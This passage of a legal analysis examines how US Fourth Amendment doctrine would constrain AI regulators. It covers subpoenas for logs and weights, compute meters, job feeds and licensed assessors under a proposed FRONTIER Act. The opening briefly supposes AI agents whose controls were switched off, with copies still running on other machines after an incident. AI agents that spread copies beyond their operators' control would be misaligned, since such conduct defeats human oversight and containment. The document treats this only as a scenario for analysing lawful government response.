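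It may be harder to tell when such an emergency has ended than when a fire is out, because copies of the agents might still be running on other machines. Officials could reasonably keep looking for copies as long as they had grounds to think some remained. They should limit themselves to that search and record the reason for each step, since a court would later compare what they examined with the danger they faced. If waiting an hour for a warrant would not have increased the danger, a judge would expect them to have asked for one.

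If inspectors lawfully looking for the cause found logs showing that an employee had deliberately switched off the controls on the agents, prosecutors could use those logs at trial under *Tyler*. But investigators would need a criminal warrant to search the employee's desk and messages for proof of a crime.

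## Can the government demand logs, model weights and customer records without entering?

The government can usually demand a company's own records about its training runs without entering the data center. An agency with the right statutory power can send an administrative subpoena without a judge's approval or any suspicion of a violation, but the company must have a chance to object before anyone penalizes it for refusing. These demands are harder to defend when they cover everything a company records, include the model weights, or go to a cloud provider for a customer's files. Courts developed the rules in cases about payroll books, hotel registers and car trips, so applying them to AI training is again a matter of inference.

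### How an administrative subpoena works

An agency official can demand records by serving the company with a subpoena that lists them and sets a deadline. A statute must give the agency this power, but such statutes are common. The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel* (2015) cites a 2002 Justice Department report that found about 335 of these powers in the federal executive branch. The company can comply, negotiate a narrower request or refuse. If it refuses, a federal agency typically has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the company can raise its objections there. The company risks contempt only if it then disobeys the court's order.

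Judges apply the test from *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946). The Labor Department wanted a newspaper publisher's records to check whether the publisher was obeying federal wage and hour law. The Supreme Court reasoned that nobody had entered or searched the publisher's premises, so the department did not need probable cause. It was enough that Congress had authorized the inquiry, the records were relevant to it, and the demand was not too broad or indefinite.

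*United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) showed that an agency needs little, if any, suspicion of wrongdoing to investigate a company. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to file reports showing how they were complying with an earlier order against collusion. Justice Robert Jackson compared the commission to a grand jury, which may investigate merely because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law. He warned that an inquiry could still exceed the agency's power if it was too sweeping and too unrelated to its proper subject. The case also shows that an agency can make a company write a new report, as well as hand over old files, if a statute authorizes it.

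In *See*, the Court required warrants for business inspections but left this system in place. *Curing Administrative Search Decay* (Hans, 2018) quotes the standard from that case, which requires a subpoena to be "sufficiently limited in scope, relevant in purpose, and specific in directive" so that compliance is not unreasonably burdensome.

*Donovan v. Lone Steer, Inc.* (1984) distinguished subpoenas for records from inspections that require a warrant. A Labor Department official entered the lobby of a North Dakota motel and restaurant and served a subpoena for payroll and sales records. The company argued that *Barlow's* entitled it to insist on a warrant. The Court unanimously disagreed, because the official had entered only a public lobby and the subpoena did not authorize him to go further. An AI regulator that would need a warrant to read a log inside a data hall could therefore subpoena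 the same log without one.

### What counts as a chance to object

In *Patel*, the police could arrest a hotel operator on the spot for withholding the guest register, so the Court required precompliance review by a neutral decision maker. That person can be an administrative law judge, who hears disputes within an agency, rather than a judge in an ordinary court.

The review is also optional, because a hearing takes place only if the operator objects and moves to quash the subpoena. The majority expected objections to be rare, since most businesses cooperate and there are few grounds for quashing a subpoena. The city had offered no evidence that hotels would regularly refuse if they were free to. The extra work for police would usually be filling in a simple form, which officers could issue themselves without probable cause.

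*See* said that an inspector in the field may not make and enforce the demand. Letting officers issue subpoenas is consistent with that rule if the officer who signs the form cannot also punish a refusal. In *Patel*, the Court was concerned that officers could otherwise use record checks as a pretext to harass a business. It gave the example of a hotel that officers searched ten times a day for three months without finding a violation.

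The Court has never prescribed an exact procedure, so an AI statute could set its own. It might give a company 14 days to object, have an administrative law judge rule within another 14, and require the company to preserve the records in the meantime. Fines should not build up during those weeks, because they would discourage companies from objecting. At $100,000 a day, a two-week hearing would cost a company $1.4 million.

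### Two New York cases about monthly data

A subpoena is normally a one-time demand for particular records. New York City has twice tried to collect complete sets of records from technology companies every month, and two judges of the same federal trial court have disagreed about whether the city may do this.

In *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of New York* (2019), Airbnb and a rival platform challenged a law that would have made them give the city monthly reports on short-term rentals, including hosts' names, addresses and contact details, the number of days rented and the fees. Judge Paul Engelmayer blocked the law before it took effect. He found that the platforms had a Fourth Amendment interest of their own in these records, which they kept confidential partly for competitive reasons. He also thought the demand was probably unreasonable because it covered so many hosts without individual suspicion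 or a tailored justification. The ruling was preliminary, and the city later settled and narrowed the law.

The second case concerns Wheely, a chauffeur company that began operating in New York in March 2026. City rules require companies like it to report every trip, including the driver, the vehicle, and the time and place of each pickup and drop-off. Companies can give each location as an address or as map coordinates precise to about three feet. The reports do not name passengers. Late or incomplete reports can bring fines of $100 to $500 per violation and a suspended license. The city says it needs the data to enforce limits on drivers' hours and to protect passengers.

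Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the city on April 10, 2026. According to Wheely's *Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2026), she accepted that the company had an interest in keeping its trip data confidential but held that its industry was closely regulated and that the rules met the *Burger* criteria. She added that the rules would be lawful anyway, because a company can get precompliance review by suing under Article 78, New York's procedure for challenging official decisions. Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026) reports that she also rejected claims under the First Amendment and the federal Stored Communications Act.

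Wheely appealed. On April 23 a Second Circuit judge temporarily halted enforcement, and on May 28 a panel refused a longer injunction but agreed to expedite the appeal. The case was still before that court on August 4, when Giannotti (2026) reported in *Privacy ‘an asymmetrical risk’ for the rich* that Wheely's chief executive was prepared to take it to the Supreme Court.

The dispute over Article 78 matters most for AI reporting rules. Wheely argues that the procedure comes too late, because a company can use it only after refusing to report, receiving a citation and exhausting its appeals within the agency. McMahon had found that no penalties would apply while such a case was under way. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) makes the more basic objection that precompliance review lets a business contest the scope of a particular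 request, while a rule that demands all records all the time involves no particular request. The Chamber also calls McMahon's reasoning circular, because if the mere availability of a state lawsuit makes the rules constitutional, anyone who brings that lawsuit must lose it.

The Chamber is right that a lawsuit over the whole rule is a poor substitute for reviewing individual demands. But a rule that applies equally to every company every month gives officials little opportunity to single anyone out, which was the abuse that worried the *Patel* majority. The more serious problem with bulk reporting is its breadth, and review before compliance doesn't fix that if the reviewer has to accept the rule as written.

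If the Second Circuit affirms only because car services are closely regulated, its decision will not help an AI regulator much, since frontier developers probably do not have that status today. If it accepts the Article 78 reasoning, governments could defend almost any standing demand for data by citing a general right to sue. Until the court rules, *Airbnb* is probably the closer precedent for AI companies, although a short monthly list of training runs would reveal far less than the names and earnings of a city's hosts.

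### Why bulk data strains the doctrine

Hans argued before either ruling that courts had designed the law of administrative searches for much smaller inspections. An inspector who reads a ledger sees one business's transactions, while an agency that collects a technology company's database learns about thousands of people who have never dealt with the agency. Copying is also so easy that the burden of complying, the usual objection to a broad subpoena, now does little to limit one.

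Another problem is that data can spread after the government collects it. In 2014 New York released taxi records in response to a public records request after trying to disguise the cab and driver numbers. A computer scientist reversed the disguise, and a graduate student then used photographs of celebrities getting into cabs to work out where they had gone. Wheely alleges that the taxi commission has since given trip data to other government bodies 42 times, 13 of them without a subpoena or warrant. AI job logs would carry a similar risk, since a competitor could learn a developer's research plans from a leak or a public records request.

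Hans proposes that courts require regulators to tailor their demands narrowly, and that legislatures limit how agencies may use and share what they collect. The tailoring requirement would go beyond the subpoena test, which requires the records to be relevant but doesn't require the agency to demand as few as it can manage with. Scalia objected in *Patel* to a similar requirement that the government use the least restrictive means. Limits on later use are easier to defend, because they protect the company without reducing what the agency can check.

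Companies may also be able to object under the First Amendment. In August 2026 the Second Circuit struck down a New York City law that made delivery companies share customer data with restaurants, as Reuters' *US appeals court declares NYC law on sharing food delivery customers’ data* (2026) reports. The court found that the law compelled the companies to disclose information about their customers, not just about their own services. An AI developer could resist handing over user lists on the same ground, though a court might treat confidential reports to a regulator more leniently than disclosure to private restaurants. This argument would be weaker against a demand for the developer's own training records.

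### Three demands on an AI developer

Suppose Congress authorizes an AI agency to subpoena records relevant to catastrophic risks from frontier models and gives recipients a proper chance to object. The agency sends one developer three demands.

An agency might demand a list of a company's training runs above 10^26 operations in the past year, with each run's dates, location, number of chips and total computation. The list is clearly relevant to a law that uses that threshold, and it would probably fit on a page. If no such list exists, *Morton Salt* suggests that the agency can require the company to write one, as long as the statute covers reports as well as existing records. There is perhaps a 95 percent chance that a court would enforce this demand.

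The agency has a good reason to want full job logs for a year, since a developer could leave a run off its list or split it into pieces. The logs would be easy to copy. At 20,000 jobs a day and two kilobytes per entry, a year of logs would take up about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a thumb drive. But most entries would describe small experiments that have nothing to do with the threshold, and the job names might reveal what the company plans to build next.

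The agency could avoid much of this by asking only about jobs that used more than 1,000 chips. If each chip performs an assumed 10^15 useful operations a second, 1,000 chips running all year would complete about 3 × 10^25 operations, less than a third of the threshold. The narrower demand would therefore cover any single job large enough to reach the threshold. To detect a run that the developer had split up, the agency could also ask for each project's monthly computing totals, then request detailed logs for any project whose total looked suspicious.

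A court would probably enforce the narrower demand (about an 85 percent chance). The chance that it would enforce a demand for complete, unfiltered logs is closer to even, and would be higher if the agency could explain why the filtered version had failed. These estimates are for a single request. A standing order for the same logs every month would be more like the law in *Airbnb*, and a continuous feed raises further problems.

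The subpoena test is poorly suited to a demand for a copy of a model's weights. The demand is definite, since everyone knows which file the agency means, and it is relevant if the agency wants to test what the model can do. The weights are also easy to copy, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. The burden comes from the risk that someone steals the agency's copy. That loss could run to billions of dollars, and the older cases about payroll records give judges little help in weighing it.

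The company would have good arguments against handing over its model weights. A power to demand "records" may not cover the weights, which are the company's product, just as a power to read a drug maker's files would not obviously let officials take its drugs. The agency could also get the same information by running tests on the company's own machines. The subpoena test doesn't formally require the least intrusive method, but a judge would find it hard to ignore an easy alternative when deciding whether the burden is unreasonable. The chance that a court would order the company to hand over a copy of the weights is perhaps one in four under a general subpoena power, but it would be much higher if Congress expressly authorized such copies and set security rules for them.

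The opportunity to object also matters more for model weights than for logs or customer records, because if someone stole the agency's copy, no later ruling could undo the theft.

### When a cloud provider holds the records

An agency might prefer to ask the cloud provider, which could be more cooperative than the developer it serves. The developer's right to object then depends on the third-party doctrine, the rule that people usually have no Fourth Amendment claim over information they gave to someone else.

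The third-party doctrine comes from two criminal cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the bank's copies of his checks and deposit slips. The Court reasoned that he had voluntarily given the information to the bank, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. Hans concluded that when regulators collect a company's data, only the company can object, even if the data describe other people.

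Two later decisions have weakened that conclusion. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators obtained records of where a suspect's cell phone had been, using a court order that required less than probable cause. The Supreme Court held that this was a search. It found location records far more revealing than bank slips. It also reasoned that people do not truly share these records, because a phone creates them automatically and nobody can easily live without one. The majority rejected the argument that an order to produce documents can never be a search.

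In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended this protection. After a credit union robbery in Virginia, the police used a warrant to make Google identify phones that had been within 150 meters of the building. The government argued that Okello Chatrie had given up his privacy by choosing to turn on Google's Location History service, and that two hours of data revealed little. The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their rights by using their phones in ordinary ways. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, so it left open the dispute over warrants that cover everyone in an area.

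Kagan's opinion could matter a great deal to AI developers because she compared location records to emails, documents and photographs that a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they sit on Google's servers. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* (2026), the reasoning extends beyond location data. A developer's code and weights fit the comparison well, since the developer made them and rents the server only to store and run them. *Miller* also depended on bank employees seeing the checks, but a provider's staff may be unable to read encrypted weights.

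The government would answer that *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* protect the intimate details of people's lives, and that a company negotiating a contract for 50,000 chips is not in the same position as someone who needs a phone. The distinction is fair, but businesses have long had Fourth Amendment rights in their own papers, and it would be odd if a developer lost those rights by renting a server instead of buying one.

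| Record | Usual holder | Closest comparison | Who could probably object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, payments and total chip use | Cloud provider | Bank records in *Miller* | Provider |
| Detailed job logs written by the customer's software | Customer, on rented machines | Stored documents in *Chatrie* | Customer, perhaps provider |
| Weights and code | Customer, on rented machines | Stored documents in *Chatrie* | Customer |
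| Conversations with a chatbot | AI developer | Stored emails in *Chatrie* | Developer, probably the user |
| Monthly electricity use | Utility | Bank records in *Miller* | Utility |

The law is least settled on chatbots. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found no federal court ruling on whether users can expect privacy in their chat histories. *Chatrie* has since strengthened users' case for that privacy.

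Even if a customer has a protected interest, it is unclear what a regulator would need to get the records. *Chatrie* concerned police looking for a criminal, and police generally need a warrant for that. A regulator checking compliance might argue that a subpoena with precompliance review is enough, as in *Lone Steer*. But the company in that case knew about the demand and was objecting to the release of its own records. A cloud customer may never learn that the provider has received a subpoena, and so would be unable to use a right to object. An AI statute should therefore require notice to the customer, with a short delay only if a judge finds that notice would probably lead to destroyed evidence.

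The Stored Communications Act, part of the 1986 privacy law that Google cited in *Patel*, may limit the government more than the Fourth Amendment does, because it requires a warrant for some kinds of customer information. An agency would do best to ask the provider for billing and usage totals and the developer for its own logs. It could then compare the two without making either company hand over the other's secrets.

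### Electricity records

Utilities hold another useful set of records, because AI chips use a lot of power. The main case on detailed electricity data is *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), which concerned homes. An Illinois city that ran its own electric utility installed meters that recorded each household's use every 15 minutes. The Seventh Circuit held that collecting the readings was a search because they could reveal what people were doing inside. It refused to apply the third-party doctrine, partly because residents who need electricity cannot realistically avoid sharing the data. But it found the search reasonable, since the city collected the data to modernize the grid, not to prosecute anyone. The court warned that more frequent readings, or easier access for law enforcement, might change the result.

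Readings every 15 minutes would also reveal much more about a data center than a monthly bill would. A site that draws 100 megawatts for half of a 30-day month and nothing for the rest uses 36,000 megawatt-hours, as does one that draws 50 megawatts throughout. Their bills would show the same total usage, but the 15-minute readings would show when the first site started and stopped drawing power. A long period of steady, heavy use might suggest a training run, though it wouldn't prove one.

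A data center's owner could not rely on the special protection that courts give to homes, so a court would probably let a regulator subpoena monthly electricity totals from a private utility over the owner's objection. The outcome is less certain for detailed readings. The owner could argue that they expose the timing of confidential work, and that *Naperville* excused the city's search because the city was not looking for violations, whereas an AI regulator would be. The regulator could reply that it is asking about machines in a commercial building, not anyone's private life. That reply would probably succeed if the request covered a limited period, such as the three months in which the agency suspects an undeclared training run. In a shared building, the readings might cover every tenant at once, and the utility's customer would often be the landlord, so a tenant training a model would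 have an even weaker claim to object.

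## Can the government require continuous electronic monitoring of AI computing?

The government could probably require AI companies to report their total computation every month and keep detailed logs on their own machines, even if frontier AI is not a closely regulated industry. Requiring a live feed of every job and customer would probably be unlawful unless the industry is closely regulated, and a court might reject it even then. These conclusions are also inferences from rulings about banks, gun shops, trucks and fishing boats.

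### Devices, reports and records

A law could require a company to install hardware or software that automatically sends an agency data such as the number of chips running, their location, or whether a training run has passed a computing threshold. It could instead require the company to submit the same information in regular written reports. Or it could require the company only to record the information and keep it until an official with proper authority asks for it.

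Company staff who write a report know exactly what the agency has learned from it. But nobody at the company reviews each reading from a monitoring device, and the company may not be sure what else the device can detect.

Who installs the device also matters. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held that officers conducted a search when they attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and used it to follow the car, because they had physically occupied private property to get information. If an agency's technicians wired a government meter into a server rack, the company could make the same argument. A company that bought and installed its own meter to meet a government specification couldn't, though it might still argue that the readings invaded its privacy.

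### Reports: the bank secrecy case

The main precedent for compulsory reports is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its regulations required banks to keep copies of checks and other customer records, and to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. The Supreme Court upheld both requirements 6–3.

The Court held that requiring banks to keep records was not a search, because the government could read the records only through ordinary legal process, such as a subpoena. It relied on *Morton Salt* to uphold the reporting requirement for the banks, because they were parties to the transactions they reported and the reports covered a limited kind of transaction that Congress had reasonably linked to crime. The Court did not decide whether depositors could object, because the depositors who sued had not shown that they made transactions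 large enough to be reported. Justices Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun, whose votes the majority needed, warned that significantly extending the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial records reveal so much about a person's life.

A duty to report each training run above 10^26 operations would closely resemble the duty to report each cash transaction above $10,000. Both cover a few large events that legislators consider risky. Bank reports name the customer, so the decision also gives some support to requiring cloud providers to report who ordered a very large run. A report on every customer would be closer to the extension that worried Powell and Blackmun, and customers have had stronger arguments of their own since *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*.

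### Records kept on site: cameras in gun shops

California's gun dealers have to record far more than banks do. Since January 1, 2024, section 26806 of the state's Penal Code has required them to run video cameras around the clock, with sound indoors, covering entrances, gun displays and points of sale. Dealers must keep the recordings for a year and certify annually that the system works. They may share recordings only in situations the law lists, such as under a court order. They must also let an inspector check the system for compliance if that access would not generally require a warrant.

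In *Richards v. Newsom*, decided on August 27, 2026, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel rejected an argument by gun dealers and gun owners that a search begins when a camera starts recording. Judge Lucy Koh wrote that the searches in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* took place when the government obtained the data. The dealers had not alleged that the state had entered their property or looked at any recording.

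The dealers also argued that the law turned them into agents of the state. Koh disagreed, partly because many gun shops already had cameras for their own protection. She cited *California Bankers*, where the Supreme Court reasoned that if many banks kept such records before the law required it, the records were evidently useful to their own business.

Judge Kenneth Lee dissented in part. He thought the law gave inspectors unbridled discretion over dealers who work from home, and that constant audio recording would inhibit political conversation. The majority replied that inspectors' powers came from other statutes, which nobody had challenged, and that section 26806 would satisfy the Burger criteria anyway. Thieves took 34,339 guns from dealers nationwide between 2017 and 2021, about 80 percent of them in burglaries, so cameras that ran only during opening hours would probably miss many of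 these thefts.

The main holding was that no search occurred, so it did not depend on the exception for closely regulated industries, although gun dealing is one. This makes the decision especially useful to an AI regulator. In the nine western states where it binds federal trial courts, including California, a duty to log every job that uses more than 1,000 chips would probably not be a search in itself. Cloud providers already record usage for billing, so they would have trouble arguing that the duty made them government agents. That argument would be stronger against a law that made them investigate what each customer was training, which they don't do for their own purposes.

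The dealers lost a separate claim that the state had taken their property, partly because they owned the cameras and could choose and install the equipment themselves. A company could have a stronger claim for compensation if the government permanently installed its own meter on the company's premises.

### Data open to inspection: truck logs

Federal law has regulated truck drivers' hours since 1935. Drivers recorded their hours on paper, and many falsified the records. In 2012 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to require electronic logging devices that connect to the engine. The resulting rule, issued in 2015, covers an estimated 3.5 million drivers.

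The devices record the date, time, location, engine hours and mileage, and identify the driver, vehicle and company. They take these readings only at set moments, such as when the engine starts, when the driver goes on or off duty, and once an hour on the road. They give the location only to within one mile. Officials can read the data without a warrant at roadside inspections and company audits.

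The Seventh Circuit upheld the rule in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016). Judge David Hamilton held that officials' inspection of the data fell within the exception for closely regulated industries and that the inspection scheme was reasonable. He did not decide whether the device itself carried out a search. In 2017, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

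The agency had limited the devices partly because of a 2011 decision, in which the same court threw out an earlier rule because the agency had given only one conclusory sentence to the risk that companies would use the devices to harass drivers. The agency then held public listening sessions and surveyed drivers. In the later case, the drivers argued that Congress wanted devices that recorded every change of duty with no human input. Hamilton answered that this might require constant video or monitoring of drivers' bodies, which would be "breathtakingly invasive."

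### Live tracking: lobster boats

The trackers on Maine's lobster boats transmit location data to the state, so officials don't have to visit a boat or ask for its records. In March 2022 a commission of Atlantic states told its members to require the trackers, mainly to reduce the risk of rare right whales getting tangled in fishing lines. It also wanted better data on lobster stocks, information for offshore energy planning, and better enforcement. Maine's rule, adopted in September 2023, requires every boat with a federal lobster permit to carry a device that records the boat's position once a minute. The device must stay on whenever the boat is in the water, even on personal trips.

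In *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025), the First Circuit rejected lobsterman Frank Thompson's challenge to the rule. Maine conceded that tracking was a search, and the lobstermen conceded that their industry was closely regulated. Thompson tried to withdraw his side's concession on appeal, but the court wouldn't let him. The court therefore never decided the two points that an AI company would be most likely to dispute, which limits the ruling's value for AI.

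The remaining question was whether the tracking met the Burger criteria. Thompson argued that tracking every minute was unnecessary because the state could have taken readings less often or tracked boats only in federal waters. The court replied that the government must show that it needs to search without a warrant, and hourly readings would still have been warrantless searches. Once the government has shown that need, its method only has to serve its purpose reasonably.

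The court also found that the rule was an adequate substitute for a warrant. The rule applied to every permit holder, so inspectors could not choose whom to track. The device transmitted only time and position, and did not "record and report everything done aboard the vessel." Limiting tracking to certain hours would not have worked, because lobstermen may haul their traps at almost any time.

The point about discretion is only partly right, because an automatic device removes the choice of whom to track, but officials can still choose whose data to study and what to do with it. The court did not examine that choice because both sides treated the tracking as the search. This discretion would matter a great deal at an AI regulator, since an official with a grievance could look through one company's readings every day without leaving the office.

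The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, filed a brief in support of Thompson. Its description of that brief, *Thompson v. Wilson*, warns that any agency could copy this approach in the many industries that courts have called closely regulated. The worry is reasonable, because under the court's reading the second criterion hardly limits how intrusive a device may be. But the third criterion still limits what a device may collect, and the court stressed how little these trackers did.

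Thompson asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Maine at first chose not to respond, and the Court then requested a response, a sign of at least some interest (Supreme Court of the United States, *Frank Thompson, Petitioner v. Carl Wilson*, 2026). The Court still declined the case on October 5 (ABC News, *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman*, 2026). The denial leaves about 1,200 Maine lobstermen subject to tracking, but it does not mean that the justices agreed with the First Circuit.

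### The rule that fell: charter boats

A federal rule required charter fishing and sightseeing boats in the Gulf of Mexico to take a position reading at least once an hour. The trackers required by Maine's rule take readings up to 60 times as often. Both rules covered personal trips.

The charter boat captains won in the Fifth Circuit in *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (2023). Judge Jennifer Elrod wrote that the government had "very likely violated the Fourth Amendment," but the court stated in a footnote that it was not deciding that question. It set the rule aside on other grounds.

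The government had relied on a fisheries law that lets it require equipment to help enforce the law, and on general clauses about "necessary and appropriate" measures. Elrod found that neither covered the trackers. Captains already had to declare each trip's purpose and, for charters, the expected time and place of return. At oral argument, the government's lawyer could not name one inaccurate report. The trackers would not show how many fish anyone had caught, and charter boats accounted for only about 0.2 percent of the Gulf's annual catch. Elrod weighed these small benefits against the loss of privacy and the price of each device, which was $3,000 plus a monthly fee for businesses that netted roughly $26,000 a year.

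The agency also failed to address personal privacy, a mistake that an AI regulator could easily repeat. Several people had objected during the public comment period that the rule violated their Fourth Amendment rights, but the agency replied only that it would keep the data confidential. The court held that this failure was a separate reason to set the rule aside.

### What separated these rules

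| | Lobster boats | Charter boats | Trucks | Gun shops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely regulated? | Yes, by concession | No | Yes | Yes, but the main holding didn't need it |
| What the device records | Position every minute | Position at least every hour | Engine and driver data at set moments, approximate location | Video and sound |
| Who holds the data at first | The state | The federal government | Driver and company | Dealer |
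| Why officials wanted it | Accurate data on stocks, protection of whales | To check trip reports | Drivers falsified paper logs | Thefts and illegal purchases |
| Private time covered | Personal trips | Personal trips | Off-duty periods, without constant tracking | Family visits to home-based shops |
| Outcome | Upheld | Set aside on statutory grounds | Upheld | Upheld |

Whether the industry was closely regulated explains the outcomes better than how intrusive the device was. Maine's tracker was more intrusive than the Gulf's, but lobstering counted as closely regulated, so Maine only had to meet the Burger criteria. The Fifth Circuit refused to group charter boats with commercial fishing, which left the federal government without its main defense.

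The truck rule's data fit its purpose best. Congress had specifically called for the device, the old records were unreliable, and the new device recorded driving time, which the law restricted. In the Gulf, the agency had no explicit instruction from Congress and no evidence that captains were lying. An AI regulator would be much safer legally with a statute that names the device and lists the readings it may take.

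Limits on use and precision helped the truck rule survive in court, but Maine won without many of them. Courts have also allowed devices to record private time when they would not work well otherwise. The data center equivalent of a personal trip is computing that has nothing to do with the law, such as a hospital's billing system or a developer's small experiments. A monitor that covers a whole building will capture such work unless its designers exclude it.

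### A monthly meter

Suppose Congress requires every data center with at least 10,000 AI chips to have a meter that reports only the site's total computation each month. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips running constantly would perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. They would need almost four months to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, while 100,000 chips would need about 12 days.

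The agency could therefore identify which sites might have hosted a run above the threshold and compare that list with what developers had reported. It would need a subpoena or a warrant to learn whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions, or whose work they were doing.

This design probably doesn't need closely regulated status. If the company reads the meter and sends the number itself, the rule is an ordinary reporting requirement of the kind upheld in *Morton Salt* and *California Bankers*, and it has about a 90 percent chance of surviving a Fourth Amendment challenge. If the meter sends the number automatically, the chance is perhaps 75 percent, because a court might call the reading a search, as Maine conceded for its trackers. The government could answer that the number is the same either way, and could cite *Naperville*, where the court called much more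 detailed readings from people's homes a search but a reasonable one.

A company can't object before every automatic reading. The law could instead let it challenge the order to install the meter before the order takes effect, and again whenever the agency wants the meter to report something new.

Companies would also cite the charter boat case to argue that the meter duplicates their own reports. The Fifth Circuit accepted that the government has some interest in checking self-reports, but it wanted a device that served the law's purpose. A computing meter does this better than the boat tracker did, because it measures the same quantity as the legal threshold. The agency could follow the truck rule by making the meter deliberately imprecise. If the meter rounded to the nearest 10^24 operations, the monthly error would be at most half a percent of the threshold, and competitors would learn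 less from a leak.

A duty to report chip locations should be about as easy to defend. A server normally stays in one building, so the report would only confirm that it was still there, whereas a boat's movements show where its owner goes. The same duty would be more intrusive for a chip in someone's laptop, so the law should cover only data center hardware.

### A feed of every job and customer

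Now suppose the law requires a live feed listing each job, the customer who ordered it, the chips it used and the time it took. At 20,000 jobs a day, the agency would receive 7.3 million entries a year from one site, compared with 12 numbers from the meter. The agency could follow a developer's research from day to day and see which customers a cloud provider was gaining or losing.

The gun shop ruling would not help the government here, because the government gets the data as soon as the feed transmits. The feed also covers far more than a report on a few large transactions. Without closely regulated status, it has perhaps a 15 percent chance of surviving a Fourth Amendment challenge. General cloud services are very unlikely to have that status, so a feed from all of them would probably fail.

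For frontier developers with closely regulated status, the chance that a court would uphold the feed might be about 45 percent. The government would cite the First Circuit's view that it need not choose the least intrusive method. Developers would reply that the court upheld the lobster trackers because they reported only time and position, while this feed reports nearly everything done on the machines. If a federal licensing law gave the industry a 55 percent chance of having the status, the overall chance of the feed being upheld would be a little under one in three.

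Congress could get much of the benefit by requiring companies to keep the full job log themselves and send the agency only a cryptographic hash of it each day. Officials could later use the hashes to check that nobody had changed the log. The monthly meter would help them detect a log that was false from the start, because the jobs in an accurate log should add up to roughly the computation that the meter recorded.

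## Does it matter who inspects, for what purpose, or whether the company agreed in advance?

All three matter, but none gives the government an easy way to avoid the Fourth Amendment's limits. If the law forces a company to open its files to a private assessor, the assessor probably counts as a government agent. Inspectors who come across evidence of a crime may give it to prosecutors, but prosecutors can't use an inspection program to gather evidence for their own cases. A license condition that requires consent to inspection probably can't justify a search that would otherwise be unreasonable.

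### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have private firms rather than federal inspectors examine the largest AI developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four cosponsors on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September committee vote and, after the Hugging Face break-in, wanted to add rules on containing models. As of September 9, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action after the referral. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

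The bill's duties grow with a developer's size. A "large" frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years, counting affiliates. It may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without paying a fee and filing an annual disclosure statement with the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security. The statement lists the company's owners, contacts and US offices, but not its data centers, so officials wouldn't learn from it where the machines are.

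A "very large" developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. It must also hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by the government. The assessor judges whether the company's safety practices keep catastrophic risk low enough that a model's benefits outweigh it. On request, the developer must give the assessor access to unredacted records, staff and systems, though it may impose narrowly tailored rules to protect its secrets.

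The assessor reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings, see whether the company has fixed a problem, or follow up on a safety incident. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can also demand the unredacted report and the materials behind it.

The bill doesn't give officials a right to enter any building. An assessor might visit a data center because the developer has to provide access to "systems," but a developer could argue that remote access is enough.

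### Would a licensed assessor be a government agent?

The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict an auditor a company freely chooses to hire. The leading case on private searches that the government requires or encourages is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), which concerned federal rules on drug and alcohol testing by private railroads. Some rules required railroads to test crews after serious accidents, while others only allowed tests, for example after a worker broke certain safety rules.

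The Supreme Court held that the required tests were subject to the Fourth Amendment because the railroads acted under government compulsion. It also refused to treat the optional tests as purely private. The government had overridden conflicting state laws and union contracts, forbidden railroads to bargain away their power to test, and given itself a right to some of the samples and results. The Court called these "clear indices of the Government's encouragement, endorsement, and participation."

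The bill's assessors, and the outside auditors that it makes every large developer hire once a year, compare with the railroads as follows.

| | Required railroad tests | Licensed assessor | Yearly compliance auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law require it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who searches whom? | Railroad tests its workers | Assessor examines the developer that hired it | Auditor examines the developer that hired it |
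| Who sets the method? | Government | Assessor proposes, government approves | Auditor, following general professional standards |
| What does the government get? | Samples and results | Full report and supporting materials | Redacted report |
| What happens after a refusal? | Worker can't do covered work for nine months | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day |

The comparison mostly supports treating the assessor as a government agent. The government decides which firms may do the work, approves their plans and can revoke their licenses. If an assessor concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model.

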